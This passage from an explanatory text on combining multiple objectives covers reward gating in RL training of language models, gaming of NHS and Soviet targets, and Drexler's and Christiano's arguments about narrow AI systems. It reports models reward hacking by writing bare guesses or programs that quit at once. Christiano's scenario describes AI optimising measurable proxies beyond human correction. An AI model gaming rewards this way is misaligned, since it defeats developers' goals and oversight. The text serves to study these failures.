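| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.200 |
| Gate | 0.581 | 175 | 0.332 |

When the rewards were weighted equally, the model learned to write only a guess. Asked for the remainder when 46<sup>925</sup> is divided by 21, a smaller model trained the same way replied with just "1", but the correct answer is 4.

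Giving brevity a tenth of the weight didn't help because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If none of the eight answers to a hard problem is correct and one is short, the short answer scores 0.1 and the others score 0. The division cancels the 0.1, so the short answer gets an advantage of √7, or about 2.65. The only correct answer in a group would get the same advantage if none of the answers were short.

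The gate, which Li and colleagues call Trust-Anchored Gating, changes the rule itself. With R<sub>P</sub> for the main reward and R<sub>A</sub> for the secondary one, the AI earns

$$f = R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}.$$

In the experiments λ was 1, so a wrong answer earned 0 whatever its length, a long correct answer earned ½ and a short correct answer earned 1. Li and colleagues prove that the AI in their model then settles on the serious attempt for any positive λ, as long as η is below 1 and ρ is above 0. On Qwen3-4B, the gate lowered accuracy by about five points compared with training on correctness alone and made the answers 44 per cent shorter.

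The gate works because it rewards brevity only when the answer is right, an interaction that a sum leaves out. The simpler rule min(R<sub>P</sub>, R<sub>A</sub>) also gives no reward for short wrong answers, but it gives none for long correct ones either. The model trained with this rule did as badly as with equal weights, solving 0.219 of the problems.

Experiments on writing computer programs gave similar results. When a fast program received the same reward as a correct one, Qwen3-4B solved 35.0% of the problems, compared with 59.3% when only correctness was rewarded. With the gate, it solved 59.5%, and its programs ran faster than those of the model trained on correctness alone. In another version, the secondary reward went to programs that finished within three milliseconds, which was too fast for any correct solution. Models trained on the sum of the rewards learned to write programs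 that quit immediately.

Somebody still has to choose the main reward. Li and colleagues propose training the model briefly on each reward alone and picking the one that changes its behaviour least, because they expect an exploitable reward to lead the model into strange new behaviour. Training on a secondary reward changed the Qwen models' behaviour between 2.8 and 23 times as much as training on correctness, so correctness was the main reward under this test every time. But the test measures how easily a model can exploit a reward, and a reward can be hard to exploit without being what anyone most wants. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee agreement with the true objective.

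### Rescaling the rewards or changing their weights

MO-GRPO and GDPO, two methods published in 2026, were designed to stop a reward from dominating merely because its numbers are larger or more spread out. MO-GRPO compares answers on each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_i = \sum_k \frac{r_{ik} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{standard deviation}(r_k)}.$$

GDPO does the same and then rescales the sum. This removes one kind of accidental weight but introduces another. If m of eight answers earn a yes-or-no reward, the gap between success and failure becomes 8/√(m(8 − m)). The gap is 2 if four answers succeed and about 3 if seven do. So if seven answers have the right format and four are correct, format counts about 1.5 times as much as accuracy for that problem. If no answer is correct, accuracy has no influence.

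The experiments differ on how much separate rescaling helps. Yuan and colleagues found that switching from GRPO to GDPO, with the weights still fixed, raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 37.53 to 52.54. In Li and colleagues' test with short answers, MO-GRPO solved 0.217 of the problems and the plain sum solved 0.220.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for GDPO on a test of whether a model can call software tools correctly. GDPO beat the plain sum by 36.38 to 27.82 under one scoring rule, but only by 52.13 to 51.27 under another. Adding rewards for format and length clearly lowered correctness with GDPO, while correctness with the plain sum stayed fairly stable. This is almost the reverse of what Yuan and colleagues found.

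Liang and colleagues also trained some models with a plain sum that didn't collapse. On school science questions, one small model's share of correctly formatted answers rose from 7 to 100 per cent, and its accuracy rose from 73.4 to 76.3 per cent. Li and colleagues' formula may explain the difference. Choosing option B in the required format is no harder than choosing it in the wrong one, so the model had little to gain by giving up on correctness. A maths answer of under 200 tokens, however, often has no room for the working. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, long reasoning could reach the 3,000-token limit before the model closed the answer block, and the model then lost both the format and length rewards.

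Yuan and colleagues' method keeps changing the weights instead. It increases the weight of a reward that is behind the others, varies a lot or has stopped improving, and decreases the weight of one that is nearly at its maximum. Removing any one of these three signals lowered accuracy by about four points. A fixed weighting that gave accuracy twice the weight of each other reward reached 45.92. Combining the adaptive weights with GDPO gave 57.24, which is below the 60.72 they reached with GRPO, so the benefits of the two remedies aren't additive.

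Adaptive weighting is based on the assumption that a lagging reward deserves more attention. A minor reward would get a large weight just because it is hard to earn, unless the developers set a standing preference against it, which the method allows. Li and colleagues' argument about hard problems may also apply. If no answer in a group is correct and only brevity varies, rescaling cancels the weight on brevity, however the developers set it. Neither study tested the other's remedy, so nobody has yet compared adaptive weights with a gate on the same task.

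Developers can also vary the reward by task. Li and Shi (2026), in *Never Stop Thinking*, trained voice assistants that reason while the user is still talking. A preference for brevity in every task made the assistants worse at questions that need several look-ups, each building on the one before. Li and Shi then used a different reward for each type of task. With reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts, every measure of correctness improved, and the share of tasks completed while listening to speech rose from 48 to about 73 per cent. Training on pairs of better and worse answers improved performance on some goals but worsened it on others, so the outcome depends on the training method as well as on how the reward is divided.

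### Training separate policies and merging them

A developer can also train a separate policy on each reward and then combine the policies, instead of combining the rewards. In 2023, Alexandre Ramé and colleagues introduced a method called rewarded soups, which fine-tunes several copies of one model, each on a different reward, and then averages the copies' parameters. The copies start out identical and usually stay similar enough for the average to work as a model. Changing the weight given to each copy changes the trade-off between the rewards without any more training.

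PRISM, Liang and colleagues' method, combines outputs instead of parameters. It trains one policy for each reward, plus a negative policy that learns to produce answers that fail on any of the rewards. To choose each token, PRISM adds up the scores that the reward policies give every possible token, each multiplied by a weight, and subtracts a multiple of the negative policy's scores. Users can change these weights after training. Liang and colleagues raised the weight of each reward policy in turn to 0.55, with the other two set to 0.25, and the model did best on the favoured measure each time.

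In theory, mixing policies should give the same result as mixing rewards. Suppose that training starts from a policy μ and that the penalty for moving away from it is the same for every reward. The best policy for reward R<sub>k</sub> alone then gives each answer a probability proportional to μe<sup>βR<sub>k</sub></sup>, where a higher β means a weaker penalty. Leaving out the negative policy, and with weights α<sub>k</sub> that add up to 1, combining these policies gives

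$$\prod_k \left(\mu\,e^{\beta R_k}\right)^{\alpha_k} = \mu\,e^{\beta\sum_k \alpha_k R_k}.$$

The right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted sum of the rewards. Separate training can therefore reach the joint optimum, but it also has the same weakness as the weighted sum. In the medical example, with equal weights, the merged policy would still favour the reckless and useless answers over the balanced one. The equation applies to whole answers, but PRISM combines scores one token at a time, so it matches the equation only approximately.

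Any advantage over a weighted sum must then come mostly from how the policies learn, or from the negative policy. Liang and colleagues argue that rewards interfere with one another when they all contribute to the same update. PRISM did best overall on science questions with all three models, but its lead varied widely. With a small DeepSeek model it scored 62.73 against 44.96 for the best alternative, and much of that lead came from format. On the harder questions it got the format right 81 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for the best alternative, while its accuracy was 33.0 against 30.8 per cent. With the largest model it led by 0.6 points overall. The reported eight-point lead with the third model seems to rest on an arithmetic error, since one of the averages doesn't match its components. Correcting it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points.

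PRISM's policies aren't fully separate either. They share one network and differ mainly in a short learned prefix, and they all learn from the combined policy's answers. When each policy learned from its own answers instead, accuracy on the tool-calling test fell from 53.46 to 52.48. Russell and Zimdars's game-playing sub-agents likewise had to learn about the policy the whole system would follow. Each added reward also increases the memory and computation needed to run all the policies.

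### Credit by subtask

Terzolo and colleagues split the reward by stages of the work. For each task they list between four and six subtasks, such as identifying the right objects or reasoning correctly about the results. After an attempt with total reward R, the model grades itself from 1 to 5 on each subtask. Subtask k with grade g<sub>k</sub> then receives the share

$$r_k = R\,\frac{g_k-1}{\sum_j (g_j-1)}.$$

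Training compares each share with the group's average for that subtask. The model also identifies the turn that decided each subtask, and training assigns most of the credit or blame to that turn and those near it.

Suppose the two science attempts that scored 0.4 had only two subtasks, collecting materials and interpreting results. If the agent that collected everything grades itself 5 for collecting and 1 for interpreting, collecting gets the whole 0.4. If the other agent grades itself 1 and 3, interpreting gets the whole 0.4. The average share is 0.2 for each subtask, so the first agent gets +0.2 for collecting and −0.2 for interpreting. With equal weights these cancel out over the whole attempt, as they would under GRPO. The improvement comes from applying the +0.2 to the turns where the agent collected materials and the −0.2 to the turns where it misread the results.

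Terzolo and colleagues point out that a model can't inflate its reward through the grades it gives itself, because the shares always add up to R, the total that the game awards. But the grades can still change what the training rewards, because the subtasks have unequal weights. In a game about crossing a frozen lake, planning a path has a weight of 0.35 and noticing the edge of the grid has a weight of 0.10. A model that credits its success to planning therefore gets a larger training signal than one that credits the same success to noticing the edge.

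The method scored 11.5 points higher than ordinary GRPO on the simulated science tasks and 9.8 points higher on the frozen lake. On questions that need several look-ups and on longer research tasks, the difference was within the margin of error. Terzolo and colleagues had expected this pattern, because subtask results varied more within the same attempt on the tasks where the method helped. The full method also lets the model reflect on failed attempts and try again, which ordinary GRPO doesn't, so the whole gain can't be attributed to splitting the reward. Each training step with the full method took more than twice as long on the frozen lake but was 11 per cent faster on the science tasks.

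Terzolo and colleagues needed several tries per task to arrive at a list of subtasks. They recommend subtasks that follow one another in time, such as planning a search, reading the results and writing the answer. When they used general skills such as reasoning and tool use instead, the model tended to name the same turn as decisive for all of them, so the method again gave every subtask credit in the same place.

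## Records of public services run by separate targets

The model that graded its own subtasks couldn't inflate its total reward, because the game awarded the total. English hospitals in the early 2000s had more influence over their scores, since they supplied much of the data. A hospital in danger of missing a waiting-time target could alter its records (gaming). It could also shorten the waits themselves, either by taking staff away from patients whom no target covered (neglect) or by pushing the delay onto another organisation with its own target (conflict). Auditors can catch gaming by checking the records, but they are less likely to catch neglect or conflict, because every figure they check may be correct.

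### Star ratings in England

From 2001 the Department of Health gave organisations in England's National Health Service (NHS) an annual rating of zero to three stars. By the middle of the decade the ratings covered about 600 hospital, ambulance and other trusts. Each rating combined about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which counted most. *What's measured is what matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) calls the system "targets and terror", because managers could lose their jobs over poor results.

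Reported performance improved. In 2002, 23 per cent of patients spent more than four hours in accident and emergency (A&E) departments. By spring 2004 only 5.3 per cent did, although more people were coming. In March 2003 hardly anyone in England had been waiting over a year for planned hospital treatment, compared with 10 per cent of the waiting list in Scotland, 16 per cent in Wales and 22 per cent in Northern Ireland, where governments published no star ratings.

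The ambulance figures suggest that a target has little effect until something depends on meeting it. Since 1996 ambulance services had been supposed to reach 75 per cent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some still managed only 40 per cent. Once the target counted heavily towards their star ratings, even the worst service reached nearly 70 per cent within a year.

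### England compared with Scotland

Scotland had the same kind of health service as England and, until its own government took over health policy in 1999, much the same policy on waiting times. *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2007) therefore compared the change in England with the change in Scotland. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both countries equally.

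Propper and colleagues first had to deal with the Scottish statistics, which left out patients with special codes, such as those who had turned down an appointment or whose treatment had low priority. In December 2002 nearly 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but leaving out the coded patients reduced the count to fewer than 79,000. Scotland seemed to have met its 12-month limit, but would have missed it under English rules. Using three data sets, the researchers found that the share of patients waiting over six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland.

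Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008), in *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, looked at how long patients had waited when they were admitted. Their regression implies these changes in waiting time, in days, between the two years before devolution and the four years from 2000.

| Length of wait | England | Scotland | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceeded by 90 per cent of patients | +0.5 | −0.4 | +0.9 |
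| Exceeded by half of patients | +4.0 | +3.0 | +1.0 |
| Exceeded by 10 per cent of patients | −21.0 | +34.4 | −55.4 |
| Average | −4.5 | +8.2 | −12.7 |

The longest waits improved most, as one would expect from a limit on waiting time. But about two thirds of the 13-day difference in the average wait comes from waits getting longer in Scotland. The estimate is right only if English waits would also have lengthened without the targets. Propper and colleagues point out that trends in Wales and Northern Ireland resembled Scotland's, which makes that assumption fairly plausible.

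The activities that could be measured showed little sign of neglect. English hospitals admitted 11 per cent more planned patients relative to Scotland, with no detectable change in emergency admissions or in how long planned patients stayed. The death rate within 30 days of admission fell by 0.33 percentage points relative to Scotland.

Waiting lists provided more evidence of gaming. Hospitals could take a patient off the list permanently or suspend one who was supposedly not ready for treatment, and these patients no longer counted towards the target. Propper and colleagues compared English hospitals by the share of their waiting patients who would breach the limit unless treated that quarter. A hospital under heavy pressure (at the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients a quarter than one under light pressure (at the 10th), but it also removed about 180 more and suspended about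 70 more. Some of these patients had probably died, recovered or gone elsewhere, and the data don't identify them.

The waits in the table run from the decision to admit a patient until the admission, so suspensions can't explain why they got shorter. Longer delays before that decision could. Healthcare Economist's *Will a VA scandal happen in England* (2014) quotes a study by Marques and colleagues covering 2006 to 2009. Official waits fell sharply in those years, but the total time patients spent waiting in hospital care did not. Patients with shorter official waits had spent longer being examined and prepared before they joined the list. For those years at least, some of the apparent gain came from shifting delay to the period before patients joined the list, which official waits didn't include.

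Propper and colleagues valued the reduction in waiting beyond six months at about £58 million a year, or 0.1 per cent of the NHS budget. This excluded any benefit to people who waited less. They also couldn't separate the effect of the targets from that of the threat to managers' jobs or the closer attention to each hospital, since England introduced all three together.

### Four hours in A&E

A cluster of results just inside a limit can look like gaming even when patients benefit. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2018) studied A&E records from April 2011 to March 2013. By then, hospitals had to treat and discharge, admit or transfer 95 per cent of patients within four hours. In 2011–12, a hospital that missed the target in a given week paid about $300 for each late patient, more than twice the average payment for treating a patient.

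The number of patients leaving A&E jumped just before the four-hour mark. Gruber and colleagues estimated the smooth curve the data would have followed without the target, then worked out how many patients left earlier because of it, and how much earlier. Affected patients spent 19 minutes less in A&E, and 14 per cent fewer of them died within 30 days. After a year, 3 per cent fewer had died.

Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, which ends the wait that the target measures. Gruber and colleagues regard the extra admissions as placeholders because they used hardly any inpatient resources, but these admissions raised the government's payments for inpatient care by roughly 5 per cent. They probably didn't cause the lower mortality. Death rates improved more for the types of patients whose waits the target shortened more. Full wards changed how many patients doctors admitted but hardly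 affected waits, and the target's effect on deaths barely changed.

This evidence is weaker than a comparison with Scotland, because the target applied across England and there were no systematic data on waits from before it. The result depends on whether the patients whom doctors hurried through were similar to the others. The two groups were similar in the characteristics Gruber and colleagues could check, but doctors may have known things about the patients that the records didn't include.

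### Corrected times, lost sight and queues of ambulances

The ambulance records were more clearly false. The number of calls answered in each minute should tail off gradually, but some trusts had a spike at eight minutes and very few responses just after it. Inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance trusts that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under eight minutes. Trusts also disagreed about what counted as life-threatening, and the share of calls they put in that category ranged from under 10 per cent to over 50 per cent.

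Bevan and Hood describe similar problems in hospitals. Nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records, though in some cases junior staff had only followed bad procedures. Another target required emergency patients to be in a hospital bed within 12 hours, and some hospitals met it by putting trolleys in hallways and classing them as beds. Surveys also cast doubt on the A&E figures. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96 per cent of patients spent less than four hours in A&E, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey recalled doing so.

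A large hospital met its target for seeing new eye patients on time by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, at least 25 patients lost their sight over two years. This neglect differs from the cases above because new patients really were seen sooner, so nobody had to falsify anything. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of measured and unmeasured tasks predicts this kind of shift. Propper and colleagues would not have detected it, because they judged quality mainly by deaths.

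The star ratings left out much of clinical care, so a hospital with three stars could have a dreadful clinical service and one with no stars could have an excellent one. One study found no relationship between stars and the quality of adult critical care. According to Bevan and Hood, a failure like the very high death rates at a children's heart surgery unit in Bristol in the 1990s wouldn't have damaged the hospital's rating.

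Conflict was most obvious outside A&E. Some hospitals kept patients in ambulances until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. This helped the hospitals meet their target, but a waiting ambulance couldn't answer another call, and Bevan and Hood cite a fatal case. The delay arose from the interaction between two organisations, the hospital and the ambulance service. There was also conflict within hospitals, which cancelled operations while the government was measuring A&E waits.

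Even a real improvement in response times could leave some people worse off. There were strong allegations that ambulance services had moved depots from the countryside to towns, where they could reach more people within eight minutes. The target counted all life-threatening calls equally, so the simplest way to meet it was to focus on the calls that were easiest to reach. It is debatable whether a town call should count as much as a rural one, but a 75 per cent target can be met even if a service neglects the most remote quarter of calls entirely.

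Nobody knows how common gaming was, because there was no systematic audit. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found it in 7 to 33 per cent of organisations. The reductions in waiting that Propper and colleagues found can be real even if a third of ambulance services falsified times, since the two findings come from different services and records.

### The return of league tables

England brought back public rankings of NHS trusts in September 2025. NHS England's *NHS Oversight Framework* sorts trusts into four segments, then ranks those in each segment by their average score across all the measures. There are separate tables for acute hospitals, ambulance services, and community and mental health trusts.

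An average can misrepresent a hospital whose performance is uneven. NHS England gives the example of a trust that is strong in many areas and weak in others, and could rank anywhere between 3rd and 90th once this variation is allowed for. The King's Fund, a health research charity, found no consistent relationship between a trust's rank on four-hour A&E waits and its ranks on planned treatment and cancer diagnosis, so a patient who needs a cancer test learns little from the hospital's A&E waits.

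One rule in the ranking has a much stronger effect than the average. NHS Providers, which represents trusts, objects that the rule keeps any trust in deficit in the bottom half, however well it treats patients. A ministry might well intend to put a balanced budget ahead of care, but a member of the public reading the table would probably not guess that the ranking does this.

When targets neglect something, the obvious response is to measure it too. The Nuffield Trust complained in *New league tables of limited use to patients* (2025) that the rankings can't include many clinical outcomes, such as cancer survival. NHS England had received 62 suggestions for new measures, but according to HTN's *NHS Oversight Framework for 2025/26 sets out changes to assessment* (2025), it postponed them all to concentrate on fewer priorities. Patient Safety Learning reports that a year later NHS England raised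 the number of measures for acute trusts from 23 to 35. In a plain average, this cuts the weight of each measure from 4.3 to 2.9 per cent. Each addition protects one value but reduces the weight of all the others, so a measure of waiting times would count for a third less, though perhaps nobody decided that it should.

Rankings can also discourage trusts from helping each other. NHS England warns that a good trust may fall in the table after taking over a struggling one, because it inherits long waiting lists. Managers who want to stay near the top might therefore avoid a takeover that patients would want. NHS Providers has asked for the financial rule to take account of arrangements that improve the finances of the wider system, presumably because a trust that accepts a cost to help its neighbours would otherwise fall in the table.

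Thea Stein, head of the Nuffield Trust, wrote in July 2026 that the public tables should be scrapped. According to Patient Safety Learning (2026), she said that they create "exactly the conditions in which gaming behaviour tends to emerge". She was making a prediction, which is reasonable given what happened in the 2000s, but she was not reporting measured gaming. A rise in removals from waiting lists would not settle whether the tables cause gaming. In *NHS struggling to keep up with demand* (2025), the Nuffield Trust had already noted thousands of removals two days after the first tables appeared, too soon for the rankings to have caused them.

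It is still unknown whether the tables have improved care. After the second set of results, NHS England reported limited change in overall performance. It also urged caution about the final results for 2025–26, because the first year-on-year comparisons would come only in 2026–27. Those comparisons will show whether trusts improved, but not whether the rankings caused the improvement. A comparison with Scotland or Wales could help establish the cause, as in the 2000s.

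### Pupils near the pass mark

Hospitals with a maximum wait had to worry about every patient near the limit, including those who had waited longest, but a school judged by its pass rate can ignore pupils who have no chance of passing. In *Left Behind by Design* (2010), Derek Neal and Diane Whitmore Schanzenbach tested whether Chicago schools ignored such pupils.

Suppose a teacher has ten spare hours, each hour raises one pupil's score by a point, and the pass mark is 60. Three pupils are on course to score 35, 54 and 80. Six hours with the middle pupil would add a pass, but all ten hours with either of the others would add none. If W counts every point equally, an hour does as much good with any of the three. If W gives more weight to children who are behind, the hours are best spent on the pupil on 35, even though this adds nothing towards the target.

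In 2002 Chicago's schools became subject to No Child Left Behind, a federal law that judged schools by the share of pupils who reached a set standard. Neal and Schanzenbach compared fifth-graders who took the state test that year with fifth-graders who had similar third-grade scores but took it in 2001, when less depended on the result.

Maths and reading scores rose noticeably for pupils in the middle of the range. The weakest pupils did no better than before, and the evidence of gains among the strongest was mixed. The researchers found a similar pattern after Chicago introduced its own system of tests and penalties in 1996. They concluded that the choice of pass mark affects which pupils get their teachers' time.

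This is neglect, and it doesn't require cheating, since the gains in the middle may be genuine. But the comparison is between two year groups, so anything else that changed in Chicago between 2001 and 2002 could have affected the results. Test scores also can't show whether teachers gave the weakest pupils less attention or gave them attention that didn't help.

### Soviet output targets

Soviet planners gave factories targets for nearly everything they made, and often had to choose a single unit for very different goods. The economist Alec Nove collected examples of the results. Factories made chandeliers too heavy because their plan was in tonnes, which Nikita Khrushchev complained about. When the furniture plan was in roubles, the easiest way to meet it was to make large, expensive sofas. Lorries made pointless journeys to fulfil plans set in tonne-kilometres (the weight carried multiplied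 by the distance).

A factory that makes heavy chandeliers to meet a target in tonnes reports its output accurately, but the chandeliers are uglier and less useful, and less metal is left for other things. Changing the unit usually changes the harm. A plan by weight discourages thin steel sheet, a plan by area would discourage thick sheet, and a plan by value rewards costly materials. A plan in pairs caused the same problem at the shoe plant, which ignored the sizes people needed.

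Conflict arose between factories along the same chain of production. A steelworks could meet its weight target by making sheet unnecessarily thick, but its customers then used more steel in every machine. If the machine builder was also judged by weight, the excess steel helped both factories and neither had a reason to complain. In Kornai and Liptak's two-level planning, the centre would at least have seen from a high shadow price for steel that something was wrong.

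Managers also had reason to produce less than they could, because planners based next year's target on this year's output. A manager who greatly exceeded the plan would face a much harder one the next year. Bevan and Hood quote Nove as saying that a wise director fulfils the plan by 105 per cent but never by 125. This ratchet effect can reduce output even when every report is accurate. False reports were also common, and inspection didn't reliably stop them because supervisors depended on the same figures and sometimes encouraged the falsification.

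The Soviet Union also made very large gains under targets, at least for a while, industrialising quickly and rebuilding after the Second World War. No similar economy went through the same decades without targets, so we can't tell from the record how much of that growth they caused. The examples of waste come from officials' speeches, newspapers and interviews with people who had left the country. They establish that the distortions occurred and that Soviet leaders knew about them, but memorable complaints are a poor basis for estimating how much output was wasted.

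### Seventeen goals for the world

In 2015 the members of the United Nations adopted 17 Sustainable Development Goals with 169 targets, ranging from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. A list this long reduces the risk of leaving something out, but it also increases the number of ways progress on one goal can damage another. The goals form 136 pairs, and the targets form more than 14,000.

In *A Systematic Study of Sustainable Development Goal (SDG) Interactions* (2017), Prajal Pradhan and colleagues tried to count the interactions between the goals. They took the official indicators for 227 countries and territories and reversed the sign wherever a lower number is better, so that a rise always meant progress. Within each country they calculated the rank correlation between pairs of indicators over time, which is 1 if the two always rise and fall together and −1 if they always move in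 opposite directions. They called a correlation above 0.6 a synergy and one below −0.6 a trade-off, and left everything in between unclassified.

Suppose a country connects more homes to electricity in each of five years, while its emissions rise for three years, jump in the fourth and drop back slightly in the fifth. Ranked from worst (1) to best (5), the years score 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on access to electricity and 5, 4, 3, 1, 2 on emissions. The correlation between the two rankings is −0.9, which counts as a trade-off.

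Synergies outnumbered trade-offs overall. Progress against poverty went with progress on most other goals. Responsible consumption and production was the goal most often involved in trade-offs, which fits the electricity example because richer countries usually consume more.

A correlation between indicators doesn't show what would happen if a government set out to improve one of them. Economic growth may raise both school attendance and access to clean water, in which case building schools would not improve access to water. The figures also come mostly from years when nobody was using these goals to guide policy. A health ministry that began to maximise one indicator could break a relationship that had held for decades, as in the causal version of Goodhart's law. Counting synergies and trade-offs also gives every pair of indicators equal weight, though one severe trade-off between food and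 water could matter more than fifty mild synergies.

Progress reports on the goals don't settle this question. The UN's *Sustainable Development Goals Report 2025* rates 35 per cent of the assessed targets as on track or making moderate progress, and 18 per cent as having fallen below their 2015 level. Goals that obstruct one another could produce these results, but so could wars and the pandemic, or governments that never seriously pursued the goals. The tally also isn't weighted by how bad each shortfall is for the people affected.

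### Shared targets and pooled budgets

One way to deal with conflict is to make several bodies answer for the same result. In 2012 New Zealand gave groups of ministries joint responsibility for ten results, such as reducing crime and long-term welfare dependence. In 2017 Rodney Scott and Ross Boyd reported substantial improvements, but without a comparison country it is hard to tell how much the joint responsibility contributed.

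New Zealand went further with its Wellbeing Budget of 2019, in which ministers had to explain how their spending would serve priorities such as mental health and child wellbeing. This brought some omitted values into the discussion before the money was divided. The budget's effects are very hard to evaluate because the whole government changed its procedure at once and the pandemic began within a year.

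Some older people in English hospitals are well enough to leave but need help at home, which the local council arranges. Delay can save the council money, while the hospital pays for the bed. England started the Better Care Fund in 2015 to address this conflict. It required hospitals and councils to agree joint plans and share a budget, with common measures such as emergency admissions and days of delayed discharge.

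The National Audit Office examined the first year, when the Fund spent £5.3 billion. Local areas had planned to cut emergency admissions by 106,000, but admissions rose by 87,000. Delayed discharges also increased. But fewer older people moved permanently into care homes, and more were still at home three months after leaving hospital. The auditors concluded that the Fund hadn't delivered the value for money the government expected.

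A shared budget gives both sides a reason to care about how hospital beds are used, but it doesn't create carers who can visit people at home. Councils were short of money throughout this period, and the population was getting older. The auditors compared results with the previous year and with local plans, which may have been too optimistic. These comparisons don't rule out that admissions would have risen even more without the Fund.

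## Arguments about societies run by many narrow AI systems

Nobody can yet examine a society in which AI systems do most of the work of firms, newspapers and ministries, so people who write about one have to reason from premises instead of results, such as the year of results that the auditors of the Better Care Fund had. Readers can still check whether a conclusion follows from its premises and ask what observation would count against it.

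### Many bounded services

Researchers studying very advanced AI have typically imagined a single agent that pursues its own goals. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking instead about services, which are tasks that a system performs for someone, such as translating a text or designing an aircraft part. Simple services can be combined into complex ones, and some services only coordinate others. Developing new services is itself a service, so the whole collection could eventually do anything a general agent could, although no part of it has a broad aim.

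Drexler's main example is a translation program, which might contain a lot of knowledge about psychology, history and geophysics because such knowledge improves translations. But its task ends when it has produced the text. If developers optimise it for quality and efficiency, spending computing time on anything except translating doesn't serve those goals. Drexler concludes that strong optimisation for a bounded task restricts what a system does.

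Dividing the work also means that nobody has to write down W. Drexler argues that researchers can automate biomedical research without defining human welfare, because separate systems can do separate tasks under human oversight. A single agent with a task as broad as curing disease would need to know what else people value.

People guide the development of new applications, with help from models that predict what people would approve of, and make the strategic decisions, but they don't have to combine the services themselves. Drexler expects competition to push people towards leaving fast tactical decisions in markets and on battlefields to AI systems. He argues that quality matters more than speed in strategy, and that a system that could make an excellent decision could equally well suggest excellent options to a person.

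Drexler also points out that a system of rational agents need not maximise any overall objective. He counts this in favour of services, since the collection then has no goal of its own that could conflict with people's goals. But the lack of an overall goal isn't enough to make the collection safe. The clinic and market offices that kept changing their days had no overall goal either, and the town did worse than it would have with a merged office.

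He acknowledges other dangers. Services could help criminals or become addictive, and competition might favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages". Organisations could still use bounded services to seek power. An owner who only wants more money might prefer an open-ended agent that finds its own ways to make it.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, agrees with much of it but objects that Drexler neglected foundation models. Developers train these large models once on broad data and then adapt them to many tasks, whereas the report could suggest that each task would have its own model trained from scratch. In *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler revisited his model in light of large language models and still described general intelligence as a property of flexible systems of services.

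The objection matters because services that share a model can share its mistakes. If a hospital's discharge service, a council's home-care service and a third service that checks their work all run on the same model, all three may overlook the same kind of patient. But a foundation model, unlike one trained only on bed occupancy, has also been trained on a great deal of writing about what people value.

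Drexler's case would look weaker if organisations that gave one open-ended agent broad authority clearly outperformed those that combined bounded services. It would also look weaker if boards and governments handed over strategic decisions that they had time to make themselves.

### Serving the operator and serving everyone else

A bounded service can do exactly what its client wants and still harm other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call an AI system directly aligned if its goals are consistent with its operator's, and socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

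In one example, Ted develops a program to screen job applications and leaves race out of the training data to avoid racial bias. The program infers race from names, addresses and schools, and repeats the bias in past decisions. Direct alignment has failed because the program doesn't do what Ted wants. In the other example, Mark develops a system that recommends posts on a social network to maximise engagement. He finds out that it greatly increases political polarisation, but leaves it running. The system does what Mark wants, but social alignment has failed.

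Ted needs better engineering. He has to work out what he wants, convey it to the program and get the program to act on it, and a mistake at any step can spoil the result. Better engineering won't help with Mark's system, which already works, but a law, a social norm, a market price or a change in the platform's design might. Korinek and Balwit recommend enforcing existing norms on developers and operators, and creating new norms that apply directly to AI systems.

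Improving direct alignment can make things worse for society. In the aquifer example with c = 1, suppose faulty software makes each office pump 3 units when it wants to pump 4. W is then 21. Once engineers fix the software, each office pumps 4 units and hits its target, but W falls to 16 because neither target includes the damage from pumping together.

Korinek and Balwit use a social welfare function as an ideal benchmark but consider it unattainable in practice, so they settle for a partial ordering, which ranks some outcomes and leaves others unranked. People might agree, for instance, that less polarisation with the same engagement is an improvement, without agreeing on how much engagement to give up for less polarisation. A regulator could then forbid the clearly worse designs but would have no guidance on the rest.

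Events can't refute their distinction, because it isn't a forecast. The distinction would matter less in practice if operators usually bore the harm their systems caused.

### Steering by what people can measure

Mark can count clicks within hours, but he can't quickly find out whether his users understand politics better. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) starts from this kind of difference in how easily results can be measured. A campaigner who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. But the campaigner can't use trial and error to find out whether Bob should vote for Alice, because that depends on whether her election would help create the society Bob wants.

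Machine learning makes trial and error much more powerful, so Christiano expects it to widen the gap between what people can measure and what they want. Examples are the gap between reducing reported crime and preventing crime, and the gap between raising reported life satisfaction and helping people live well.

Suppose a police force has 100 hours to spend and wants fewer reported crimes. An hour of patrolling prevents one crime, and therefore one report, while an hour of discouraging victims from coming forward removes half a report. The force patrols, so it prevents 100 crimes. A program then searches thousands of strategies and finds ways to make patrolling twice as effective and discouragement five times as effective. Patrolling now removes 2 reports an hour and discouragement removes 2.5, so the force switches to discouragement, which removes 250 reports and prevents no crimes. If the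 program had only doubled the effect of both methods, the force would have kept patrolling and prevented 200 crimes. A better search therefore does harm only if it improves deception much more than real work.

In Christiano's scenario, people at first notice such failures, choose better measures and ban the worst tactics. As the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer make these repairs unaided. They hand the work to systems that also learn by trial and error and also pursue something measurable. Some countries may slow down, but they fall behind economically and militarily. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people actually get richer for a while.

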